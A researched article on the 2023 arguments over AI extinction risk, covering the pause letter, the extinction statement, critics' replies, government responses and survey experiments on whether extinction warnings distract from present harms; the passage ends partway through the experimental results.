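# Arguments made to governments against the AI extinction framing in 2023

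## The two warnings of 2023 and the government decisions that followed

In 2023 two open letters warned governments that advanced artificial intelligence might escape human control or cause human extinction. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published one in March, and the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published the other on 30 May. Ethics researchers, sceptical scientists, open-source advocates, civil-rights organisations and unions told the same governments that this danger should not be their first priority, or should not be the basis for regulation.

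That autumn two official texts named both catastrophic and everyday dangers from AI. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 (President Trump revoked it in January 2025), and the governments at a British summit issued the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November. Officials in Washington were already describing both kinds of danger before the second letter came out, so the mixture may not have been a compromise between the two camps.

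### What the letters asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually called the pause letter, is dated 22 March but reached the press a week later. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to pause, publicly and verifiably, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released that month. The pause was to last at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree to it quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". In the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers explained that they did not want to ban AI research in general or products already on the market.

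The letter's requests to policymakers drew less notice than its call for a pause. The signatories wanted new regulators for AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large stocks of computing power, watermarks to tell real material from synthetic, auditing and certification, legal liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption. The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter, and most of that list can be supported without any view on the subject. Four rhetorical questions near the beginning concern propaganda, jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace us, and losing control of civilisation. The first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper critical of large language models, whose authors soon objected to the letter in public.

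According to Fortune (2023), physicist Max Tegmark and former Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn co-founded the institute. The letter's signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world. The letter had more than 1,000 names within days and eventually over 31,000.

The 22-word extinction statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the main signatories: Bengio again, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the chief executives of three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

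The statement deliberately contains no policy request. Its preamble, partly reproduced in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), says that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short text might open up discussion. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement posted on the forum LessWrong, expresses the hope of bringing the subject further "into the overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice in politics and still be taken seriously. The pause letter's influence might therefore have appeared in government texts as a specific measure, such as a register of large computing clusters, whereas the extinction statement could only affect what officials talked about and the words they used.

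### Two framings, and people who held both

In the extinction framing, AI policy is chiefly about preventing human extinction or permanent loss of human control. In the present-harms framing, it is chiefly about harms already occurring, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and bad working conditions. Both definitions include the word "chiefly" because few of the people involved dismissed the other side's concerns altogether.

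Bengio signed both letters, but the worries he described to the Associated Press that May were about people using AI to destabilise democracies, mount cyberattacks and spread disinformation. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that regulators could manage "urgent, ongoing harms" as well as future catastrophes, and his organisation's press release includes a similar line. In October the Future of Life Institute and the youth organisation Encode Justice published a joint letter on AI licensing with "Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats" in its subtitle. The two sides disagreed mostly about which risks should come first and how much weight each deserved. This makes influence harder to trace, because many people on either side could have written a government text that mentions both kinds of risk.

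### How governments reacted between March and June

Washington responded coolly to the pause letter. On 30 March a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about it. According to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, she replied that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document of October 2022 with five principles for automated systems, already addressed a number of the letter's concerns. Otherwise, she referred five times to a "comprehensive process". Five days later Biden (2023), in *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*, spoke of risks to society, the economy and national security, and mentioned bias and disinformation. "It remains to be seen," he said when a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous. "It could be."

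On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris and nine senior officials met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and Biden dropped by. The White House described the subject as "both the current and potential risks" of AI to individuals, society and national security. The evening before, in the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), a senior official had given reporters a fuller list of risks: safety and security, civil rights, privacy, trust in democracy, and jobs. The official also announced that the Office of Management and Budget would issue guidance on federal agencies' own use of AI. Extinction did not come up. Jen Easterly, the head of the US cybersecurity agency, had sounded more alarmed in April, when, MeriTalk reported, she called AI "the biggest issue that we're going to deal with this century" and compared it to nuclear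 weapons.

The pause letter arrived while the European Parliament was preparing its position on the AI Act, a law that sorts uses of AI by level of risk. On 17 April twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) working on the law published a reply. They disagreed with some of the letter's "more alarmist statements" but accepted its core message that AI's rapid development needed serious political attention. They promised rules specifically for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, and asked Biden and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to convene a world summit. They attributed their change of mind to the sudden spread of powerful AI and mentioned the pause letter only after that.

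The British government moved furthest. In late March it had published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators under a "pro-innovation" approach. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. The joint account in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) says they discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security "to existential threats". Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges 'Existential' Risk Of AI* called this Sunak's first public acknowledgement of an existential risk from AI. The extinction statement was published six days later, and Sunak shared it online. STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reports that he wanted people to "be reassured". On 7 June he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety.

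None of this led to tighter laws. *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) described the government as still "keenly light touch" the day after the statement came out, and in October Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

### Who objected, and to what

The objectors fell into four groups. AI ethics researchers studied how existing systems discriminate, mislead or exploit. Some scientists doubted the technical arguments for expecting catastrophe. Open-source advocates wanted developers to remain free to publish open weights, which are model parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Civil-rights organisations and trade unions spoke for people whom automated systems were already screening, watching or managing. The objectors' claims did not divide neatly by group, and a minister could accept one and reject the rest.

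Some argued that the risk is not real, or that nobody can say anything useful about it. Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer, took the second, milder position in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023). He doubted the value of long-range thinking about AI because, he said, extrapolation in mathematics often does no better than chance.

Others granted that the risk might be real but denied that it should come first. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a federal body of outside experts that advises the President, took this view in a two-sentence statement in October, NAIAC's *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023). It wrote that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks" or from consideration of AI's benefits. The committee's position rests on the distraction argument,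 the claim that attention to extinction risk comes at the expense of present harms. The linguist Emily Bender made the argument more rudely on the day of the extinction statement, in a tweet that Goudarzi (2023) quoted. She wrote that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to divert attention from data theft, energy use and bias.

According to the regulatory capture argument, leading AI companies promote fear of catastrophe to obtain rules that smaller rivals cannot meet. Certification and audits cost a small firm proportionally more than a large one, and a developer who has published a model's weights cannot track every copy. The argument can hold even if the risk is real, because a real danger can still lead to rules that favor incumbents.

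The remaining complaint was that the people affected were left out of the discussions. The guest lists from May partly support this. Four chief executives attended the White House meeting and three attended the one in Downing Street, but no union or civil-rights group was at either. The White House said that it was also consulting advocates and civil-rights organisations.

If officials had accepted these claims, each would probably have had a different visible effect. A government that thought the risk unreal would have left catastrophe out of its texts. One that accepted only that present harms should come first would have kept catastrophe in but given present harms more space, money or legal force. A government concerned about favoring incumbents would have exempted small firms or open models, and one concerned about exclusion would have invited and consulted more widely, perhaps without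 changing the wording of its texts.

### The decisions still open

Four decisions were open to influence in the second half of 2023. The US executive order needed no vote in Congress, so the people to persuade were White House staff and the agencies they consulted. Britain controlled the agenda and guest list for its summit, but the declaration needed the consent of every signatory government. Ministers announced the venue in August in the UK Government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*. They described the subject as "frontier AI", their term for general-purpose models at least as capable as the best then available. In the US Senate, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, gathered executives, researchers and advocates in closed AI Insight Forums to prepare legislation, but Congress passed no general AI law that year. The EU AI Act, which the Commission had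 proposed in 2021, was the furthest advanced, and the open question was how it would treat foundation models.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22–29 March | Future of Life Institute dates, then releases, the pause letter |
| 17 April | Twelve members of the European Parliament call for a world summit |
| 4 May | Harris meets four AI chief executives |
| 24 May | Sunak meets three AI chief executives |
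| 30 May | Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 7 June | Sunak announces the summit |
| 14 June | European Parliament adopts its position on the AI Act |
| 13 September | First Senate AI Insight Forum |
| 26 October | Sunak speaks on AI risk in London |
| 30 October | Biden signs the executive order |
| 1–2 November | Bletchley summit; governments issue the Declaration on the first day |
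| 6 December | Last Senate AI Insight Forums |
| 8 December | EU negotiators reach a provisional deal on the AI Act |

### What counts as evidence of influence

Officials seldom name the people who persuaded them, and advocates have every reason to claim success, so it is hard to tell whether an argument influenced a decision. Five tests help: whether the advocates had access to the drafters, whether the argument came before the decision, whether the wording matches, whether insiders confirm the influence, and whether other explanations fail. A convenient case for trying these tests is whether the extinction statement led to Sunak's 7 June announcement of the summit.

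Altman, Hassabis and Amodei plainly could reach the people who drafted the announcement, or someone those people listened to. They had been in Downing Street two weeks earlier, and Hassabis and Amodei supplied quotations for the announcement itself. But access did not guarantee influence. Altman and Amodei had also met Harris on 4 May, and the White House's account of that meeting does not mention extinction.

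Order in time is the most decisive of the five when it counts against a claim, because dates can refute a claim outright. The extinction statement came eight days before the summit announcement, so it could have contributed to it. It cannot explain the phrase "existential threats" of 24 May, which appeared six days before the statement. The pause letter could explain that phrase, and so could whatever the three executives told Sunak that afternoon. The same rule applies to the objectors, since a passage in the executive order that repeats the AI Bill of Rights has a source in October 2022, months before the pause letter was published.

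Shared wording is stronger evidence of a source when the words are unusual. The UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* refers to experts who had warned "last week" that AI might endanger humanity much as "pandemics or nuclear weapons" do. Easterly had already made the nuclear comparison in April, so that comparison alone is weak evidence, but the pairing with pandemics and the reference to the previous week leave no real doubt about the source. On 26 October, in the UK Government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak quoted the whole sentence and added that some experts think the danger will never arise. Words such as "safety", "bias" or "trustworthy" were in everyone's documents by then, so they can't be traced to a particular source.

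Dragoș Tudorache, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, said in ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) that Sunak began sounding the alarm in earnest only after the March letter. But Tudorache was watching from Brussels and had a rival approach to regulation to defend. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, was better placed to know Sunak's reasons. He told the same outlet that Sunak had chosen existential risk to avoid duplicating work in forums such as the G7, though as a government envoy he may have had an interest in giving a favorable reason.

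A claim that passes those four tests can still fail the last if the government would have made the same decision anyway. The summit has several other possible origins. The European parliamentarians had asked for one seven weeks earlier, G7 leaders had discussed AI in Hiroshima in May, and ITPro Today reported that observers thought Britain was looking for relevance after Brexit. The extinction statement probably shaped how Sunak presented the summit, but the case that it caused the summit is much weaker.

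The leading rival explanation for the executive order is the administration's own earlier thinking. On the press call before the May meeting, the senior official argued that reducing the harms "present in these technologies today" would also provide the basis for dealing with much more powerful systems later. Officials with that view could have written an order covering both sets of risks without the objectors' influence. Crediting the objectors therefore requires finding something in the text that the White House was not already inclined to include.

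## How AI ethics researchers answered the pause letter

On 31 March 2023, days after the pause letter's release, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. The letter's first footnote cited their paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". They supported some of the letter's requests but thought that the signatories had misunderstood where the danger came from, and that governments that followed the signatories' advice would therefore regulate the wrong thing.

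### The paper in the first footnote

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether language models, which learn to predict words from huge collections of text, can be too big. They began with carbon dioxide emissions, citing an estimate that training a single model, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. They also warned that text from the internet overrepresents people with easy access to it, along with their prejudices, and that nobody can check a collection that is too large to document. They recommended that developers gather only as much text as they can document. Their best-known argument is that a language model has learned which words tend to go together but has no intention of communicating anything, so readers supply the meaning themselves.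 They called such a system "a stochastic parrot" (stochastic means governed by probability). Readers who forget that the meaning comes from them can do real damage, as when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

The most disputed claim in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is that language models understand nothing. The paper supports it with a theoretical argument and with experiments on models such as Google's BERT, released in 2018, which did worse once researchers removed superficial clues from the test questions. That evidence cannot settle whether later systems understand language. But the paper's points about documentation, bias and responsibility would hold even if they did.

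According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, the pause letter cited a dozen pieces of research to support its claim that systems with "human-competitive intelligence" pose profound risks. Bender and her co-authors had better grounds to object than most critics, because they had argued almost the reverse, that systems without understanding are dangerous because people believe they understand.

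Gebru and Mitchell had led Google's Ethical AI team together. Google forced both of them out over the paper containing their earlier warning, according to the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. Google dismissed Gebru after she refused to take her name off the paper, according to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*. Mitchell's name appears on the published version as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

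### What the four authors accepted and rejected

The four researchers who replied in DAIR (2023) agreed with several of the letter's recommendations. They singled out watermarks and provenance systems, which record where a piece of media came from, and noted that they had proposed both in 2021. They also agreed that unelected technology executives should not decide how AI develops, but they did not want to leave the decision to academics either, because many academics depend on Silicon Valley for money.

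The researchers objected most to the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds". In their view, describing software as a mind leads people to trust its output too much and makes the software seem responsible for what its makers did. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. For lawmakers who regard AI as a product rather than an agent that might escape, the obvious policy is to hold the seller responsible instead of trying to contain the AI.

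The researchers attributed the letter's emphasis to longtermism, the view that protecting the very long-term future is a leading moral priority because so many people may live in it. They called it a "dangerous ideology" that ignores actual harm. They wrote that the Future of Life Institute broadly shares a vision in which enhanced "posthumans" colonise space and create trillions of digital people. They were more dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed the letter than surprised that the institute had published it.

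The objection that extinction fears rest on concern for future people is weak as an argument about whether the risk is real. People's reasons for worrying about extinction are not evidence of how likely it is, and someone who cares only about people alive today would still want to avoid it. The objection is better as an argument about priorities. If trillions of possible future people count as much as those alive now, a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction can outweigh almost any present injustice, and a government has no obligation to accept that calculation.

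The researchers also claimed that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. They listed worker exploitation, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. This was an overstatement, because the watermarks they had just praised are a response to synthetic media, and the letter's signatories also wanted legal liability for harm. But they were right about workers and data, since none of the letter's requests would have helped the people who filter disturbing material for AI companies or the artists whose work those companies use for training.

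Their own proposals began with transparency. Companies would disclose their training data and the design of their models, and people would always know when they were looking at synthetic media. Companies would also have to make their tools safe and would be accountable for what the tools produce. Regulators would prevent exploitative labour practices, and the people most affected, including migrants, gig workers and artists, would have a say. They did not explain which agency would do all this or under what law. They insisted that the race to build larger models was a choice driven by profit, and that companies and governments could change it. The letter's signatories must have believed something similar, since they asked laboratories to stop for six months.

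Mitchell made a narrower objection, telling Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut whose work the letter also cited, disagreed with the letter for a different reason. She had argued that present-day AI could already worsen existential threats such as nuclear war and climate change by influencing human decisions. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she said. Her position does not fit neatly into either framing, since it concerns both existing systems and civilisational disasters.

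### Narayanan and Kapoor on containment

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor answered the letter in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They agreed that misinformation, work and safety were three of the main areas of AI risk, but thought the letter had picked a speculative version of each and ignored the version that was already hurting people.

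| Subject | Version they considered speculative | Version they considered real |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Malicious groups flood the internet with propaganda | People rely on plausible answers that are false |
| Work | AI makes all jobs obsolete | Companies use artists' work without payment and gain power over workers |
| Safety | Nonhuman minds replace humanity | Attackers hijack AI assistants and steal personal data |

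The researchers had some evidence on misinformation. They argued that propagandists find it hard to distribute false stories but have never had much trouble writing them. Meanwhile, the news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed with the letter's "containment mindset", which treats AI like nuclear weapons or human cloning. Many people know how to build language models, which cost far less to build than nuclear weapons. A compressed model of about four gigabytes, roughly as capable as GPT-3, could already run on a 2020 laptop. They recommended product safety and consumer protection law instead, with different rules for search engines, medical tools and personal assistants.

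The laptop example proves less than they suggested. It shows that governments could not recall models already in circulation, but the signatories had asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which very few companies could train in 2023.

They also thought the letter would help the companies it criticised, because repeating a company's claims about how powerful its product is advertises the product, and fear of misuse gives the company an excuse for secrecy. OpenAI had already cited that fear as one reason for publishing so little about GPT-4.

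They were more moderate than DAIR about the distant future and recognised a need to think about AI's long-term effects. Techdirt reported that Narayanan called the letter's existential worries "valid long-term concerns" but said people had "strategically deployed" them to divert attention from present harms. "Strategically" implies intent, which is much harder to show than an effect. Even the effect is uncertain, and experiments have since tested whether warnings of extinction reduce concern about present harms.

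When the extinction statement came out on 30 May, Narayanan replied with different co-authors, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research group fast.ai. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), they did not deny that AI might one day wipe out humanity, but argued that a "rogue human" using AI could do most of the same damage much sooner. They also argued that the executives who had signed the statement were the people best placed to abuse the technology.

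The researchers then presented the signatories with a dilemma. If the signatories thought that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they argued, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. If the danger was distant and depended on an unforeseeable scientific advance, more urgent harms should come first. This dilemma leaves out a danger that is twenty years away and takes twenty years to prepare for. The researchers partly allowed for this by endorsing the precautionary principle and calling for institutions that could handle both new and existing risks.

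They also doubted that anyone who neglected existing risks could deal with future ones. A senior White House official had made much the same point on the press call of 3 May, almost four weeks before the article appeared, so the White House could not have got the idea from the article.

### AI Now and the power of the companies

Sarah Myers West, AI Now's managing director, complained that the pause letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now", according to the AI Now Institute. She gave a fuller answer two weeks later in *AI Now 2023 Landscape*, written with Amba Kak (Kak and Myers West, 2023). They wrote mainly about who owns AI systems and very little about what those systems might become. In its summary of the report, the AI Now Institute describes the central problem as the concentration of economic and political power in large technology companies.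 Those companies have the most data and computing power, and they have persuaded governments to treat them as national assets in a race with China.

Kak and Myers West wanted companies to show that their products do no harm before releasing them, as governments already require for medicines. They were wary of relying on outside audits, which leave people outside the company to find the problems. On this they disagreed with the pause letter's signatories, who wanted more auditing. They also favoured bans on some uses of AI, such as software that claims to read employees' emotions.

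The AI Now Institute's account of the industry conflicts with that of the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor thought language models were cheap to build and getting cheaper, while AI Now argued that only a handful of companies could afford the largest ones and cited an estimate of $20 million in computing costs for one Google model. Both can be right, since training a leading model costs a great deal and adapting or running a smaller one costs little. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would lead a legislator to write rules for each application, while AI Now's would lead to rules for the companies that develop the models. On that question, AI Now was closer to the pause letter's signatories than to the letter's other critics.

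*Zero Trust AI Governance* was published in August by the AI Now Institute and the advocacy groups Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. The three groups accused industry leaders of warning about extinction and calling for regulation in public while lobbying against accountability in private. With stakes that high, they argued, nobody should rely on the companies' good intentions. A reader could accept this argument without deciding whether AI might cause extinction. The groups asked governments to enforce existing laws immediately, to write simple prohibitions that officials can easily apply, and to make companies prove at every stage that their systems are not harmful.

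### *Nature* and the FAccT researchers

In late June the editors of *Nature* adopted the distraction argument in an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for serious discussion of actual risks.

In July, the philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly, who directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objected in *Nature and the Machines* (2023) that it is absurd to assume people cannot worry about two things at once. They also argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Their example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. For a danger to the whole species,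 they suggested a very crude upper limit of about one in ten million, the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight.

Price and Connelly's case against dismissing the risk altogether is strong, but it doesn't show how much of a minister's time the risk deserves. People can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee can hold only a limited number of hearings. Price and Connelly also conceded that AI differed from the *Challenger* disaster, where the engineers who gave the warning had designed the part that failed.

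A much milder text, the "Statement on AI Harms and Policy", had come out earlier in June from the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which had published the "Stochastic Parrots" paper two years before. ACM (2023), the computing society that runs the conference, had scheduled it for 12 to 15 June in Chicago. The conference's executive committee and other researchers signed the statement there. It had more than 150 signatures when VentureBeat covered it, and later more than 250.

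The signatories welcomed "growing calls" to develop AI in the public interest. They said they had long anticipated in their research harm from "AI systems of all levels of complexity and capability", including algorithms that deny people healthcare and language models that spread misinformation. "We already have tools to help build a safer technological future," they wrote, and urged policymakers to use them. They did not mention extinction, longtermism or a pause in the statement.

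This restraint probably helped the statement attract signatories from both sides. Gebru, Narayanan, Kapoor and Myers West signed it, and so did David Krueger and Roman Yampolskiy, who both regard extinction from AI as a serious danger. Haydn Belfield, from the same centre as Price and Connelly, also signed. They could all agree that governments should use the tools they had. The two sides disagreed about which risks should come first, and the statement left that open.

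### What the letter's supporters answered

Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, told Reuters that both short-term and long-term risks deserved serious attention. He said of the researchers who objected to being cited, "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." That defence fails for "Stochastic Parrots", because the sentence concerned systems with human-competitive intelligence and the paper denied that language models understand anything.

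Tegmark had a better answer to the suspicion that the letter was a commercial manoeuvre by Elon Musk. He found the idea "quite hilarious" and said that Musk had no part in drafting it. The suspicion was reasonable, because the Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. But Tegmark's reply didn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that exaggerating AI's power would help the companies whatever the letter's organisers intended.

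Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety stood by the letter, which also cited his research. He told Reuters that it was sensible to consider "black swan" events, which seem unlikely but would be devastating. That is a good reason for governments to consider catastrophic risks, but it does not settle how to rank them against other concerns.

The charge of longtermism fits poorly with the reasons Yoshua Bengio gave for his concern. In May 2023 he described worries about people misusing AI, which someone can fear without expecting a future with trillions of digital people. Even if the institute behind the letter held longtermist views, not all of the signatories did.

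The institute's lobbying in Brussels is evidence against part of the charge of neglect. In a July paper on the EU AI Act, the Future of Life Institute (2023) asked for a definition of general-purpose AI broad enough to cover systems that threaten elections and "our information environment". It also wanted the law to cover systems that can act in the world or plan far ahead, so it was still concerned about loss of control.

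In August, Brauner and Chan, two young AI safety researchers, tried to reconcile the camps. In their *Time* article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, they argued that solving AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. This is true where one measure serves both purposes, as disclosure or legal liability might, but some problems need separate measures. Paying artists for their work would not make an advanced system easier to control, and securing a laboratory would not stop a biased algorithm from denying someone medical care.

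### How the argument reached officials

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had set out the present-harms argument in Washington before the pause letter appeared. The White House was already pointing reporters to the Blueprint on 30 March, the day before DAIR's reply to the letter appeared, so the reply cannot explain that first response, though it may have contributed later.

The people behind the Blueprint came from the same circles as the critics. VentureBeat noted two former White House advisers among the FAccT signatories: Alondra Nelson, who had been acting director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had worked on the Blueprint. Nelson had left the administration in February. After signing, she quoted the view of a working group she belonged to, that "present-day harms" and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both needed urgent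 attention. This pairing of present and future dangers closely matches the one in the executive order that October, but it also matches the White House's 4 May reference to "current and potential risks". The similarity is better evidence of a shared way of thinking than of Nelson influencing her former colleagues.

AI Now also had connections in government before 2023. Several of its members joined the Federal Trade Commission in 2021 to advise the chair's office on AI, and AI Now wrote that ChatGPT appeared during their last month there. It still had access to lawmakers in 2023. Its publications list for that year includes testimony to Congress by Kak on data minimisation in October and by Myers West on algorithms and competition in December, as well as Kak's remarks at the Bletchley summit. AI Now had worked on competition and privacy long before the extinction statement, so its witnesses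 were pursuing their own agenda more than rebutting the statement. The December testimony and AI Now's submission that month on the Office of Management and Budget's guidance for federal agencies came too late to affect the executive order, though the submission could still have affected the guidance.

Biden met at least one of the FAccT signatories, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and is known for her research on bias in facial recognition. She was among a group of AI experts who spoke with him in San Francisco on 20 June.

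The critics made their most specific request in Europe. According to the Mozilla Foundation, the European Commission's original draft of the AI Act largely exempted developers of general-purpose models. In mid-April Kak, Myers West, Gebru and several others published a brief against the exemption, with 57 further signatories. They wanted rules to cover a model's whole life, starting with its original development. Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) reproduces their argument that developers must be accountable for the data they use and the design choices they make.

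Three or four days later, on 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament promised rules for foundation models. SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) noted that their letter followed the experts' appeal. The brief came just early enough that it could have influenced the promise, but the idea was already in circulation. As the AI Now Institute recorded, EU governments had written a definition of general-purpose AI into their draft in November 2022, and the Future of Life Institute had proposed its own that same month. On this question, the pause letter's organisers and some of their fiercest critics were asking Parliament for much the same thing, so neither group can take sole credit for the result.

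### Where the critics stand now

Narayanan and Kapoor developed their objection to containment into a broader theory. In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay of April 2025 for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, they compared AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguished progress in AI research from the slower work of turning research into products and getting organisations to use them, which they expected to take decades. They argued that governments should therefore make society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and should not try to restrict the technology to a few trusted organisations. The theory is mainly about adoption, so rapid progress on capability tests does not refute it. Evidence that a system can do serious damage before most organisations have begun to use it would challenge it more.

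Bender has stayed closer to her 2021 position. In August 2023, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, argued in the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that the real threat was wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. Their book *The AI Con* followed in May 2025. They regard "AI" as largely a marketing term and think that people who predict catastrophe and people who predict abundance both exaggerate what the same products can do. Much of their case therefore depends on the systems' abilities being limited.

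In its 2025 report on "artificial power", the AI Now Institute asked whether OpenAI's power, tied to Microsoft's, is good for society, and set aside the question of whether ChatGPT is useful. The institute now wants researchers to connect AI with its campaigns against "tech oligarchy" and for economic populism. If models become much more capable, the companies that control them will probably become more powerful too, which would strengthen the institute's argument.

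## Whether extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms

AI Now and the editors of *Nature* both used the distraction argument against the warnings of 2023, and like most people who made it, they stated it briefly and offered little evidence. With its steps written out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Extinction warnings make people pay more attention to the possibility of extinction.
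2. Attention is limited, and the extra attention comes largely from present harms and not from subjects unrelated to AI.
3. Present harms that receive less attention also receive less action.
4. Extinction warnings therefore lead to less action on present harms.

Most of the disagreement is about the second step of the argument, that attention to extinction reduces attention to AI's present harms. A minister who starts worrying about extinction might instead neglect an issue unrelated to AI, such as fisheries, or might take every danger from AI more seriously, including biased algorithms.

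The argument also depends on whose attention is meant. The public might care less about discrimination after reading about extinction, officials might hold hearings and write rules on the wrong subjects, and funders and government agencies might move money or staff from present harms to catastrophic ones. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, a ministry could reassign its AI team even if voters still worried about bias. Researchers have tested the claim about the public directly, but the evidence on officials is indirect, and there is very little on money.

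Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out a more detailed version of the argument. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. They found little evidence that it causes any of these effects. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, for example, but ChatGPT's success explains that more simply. They concluded that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accepted that some trade-offs are possible. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he had a stake in the conclusion. Their reasoning is mostly sound, but a lack of evidence for an effect is weak evidence against it when few people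 have looked for it.

### The experiments on public opinion

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this question in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before they had the data.

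Each participant in the main treatment groups read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read only about existential threats, another about immediate dangers, and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in style.

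Hoes and Gilardi ran their first experiment on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 participants in the United States. They asked how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, but then realised that people might be confusing how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be. The second experiment, on 21 May, had 1,500 participants in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. This time they asked separately about likelihood within ten years and about impact if the outcome occurred. In the third, on 13 June, they asked 4,800 participants in the United States about capability, likelihood and impact. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

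Reading the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The distraction argument, though, depends on whether ratings of immediate harms fell. The table shows how those ratings changed among people who had read the existential headlines. The adjusted P value is the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance, corrected because the researchers tested many hypotheses. Researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

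| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
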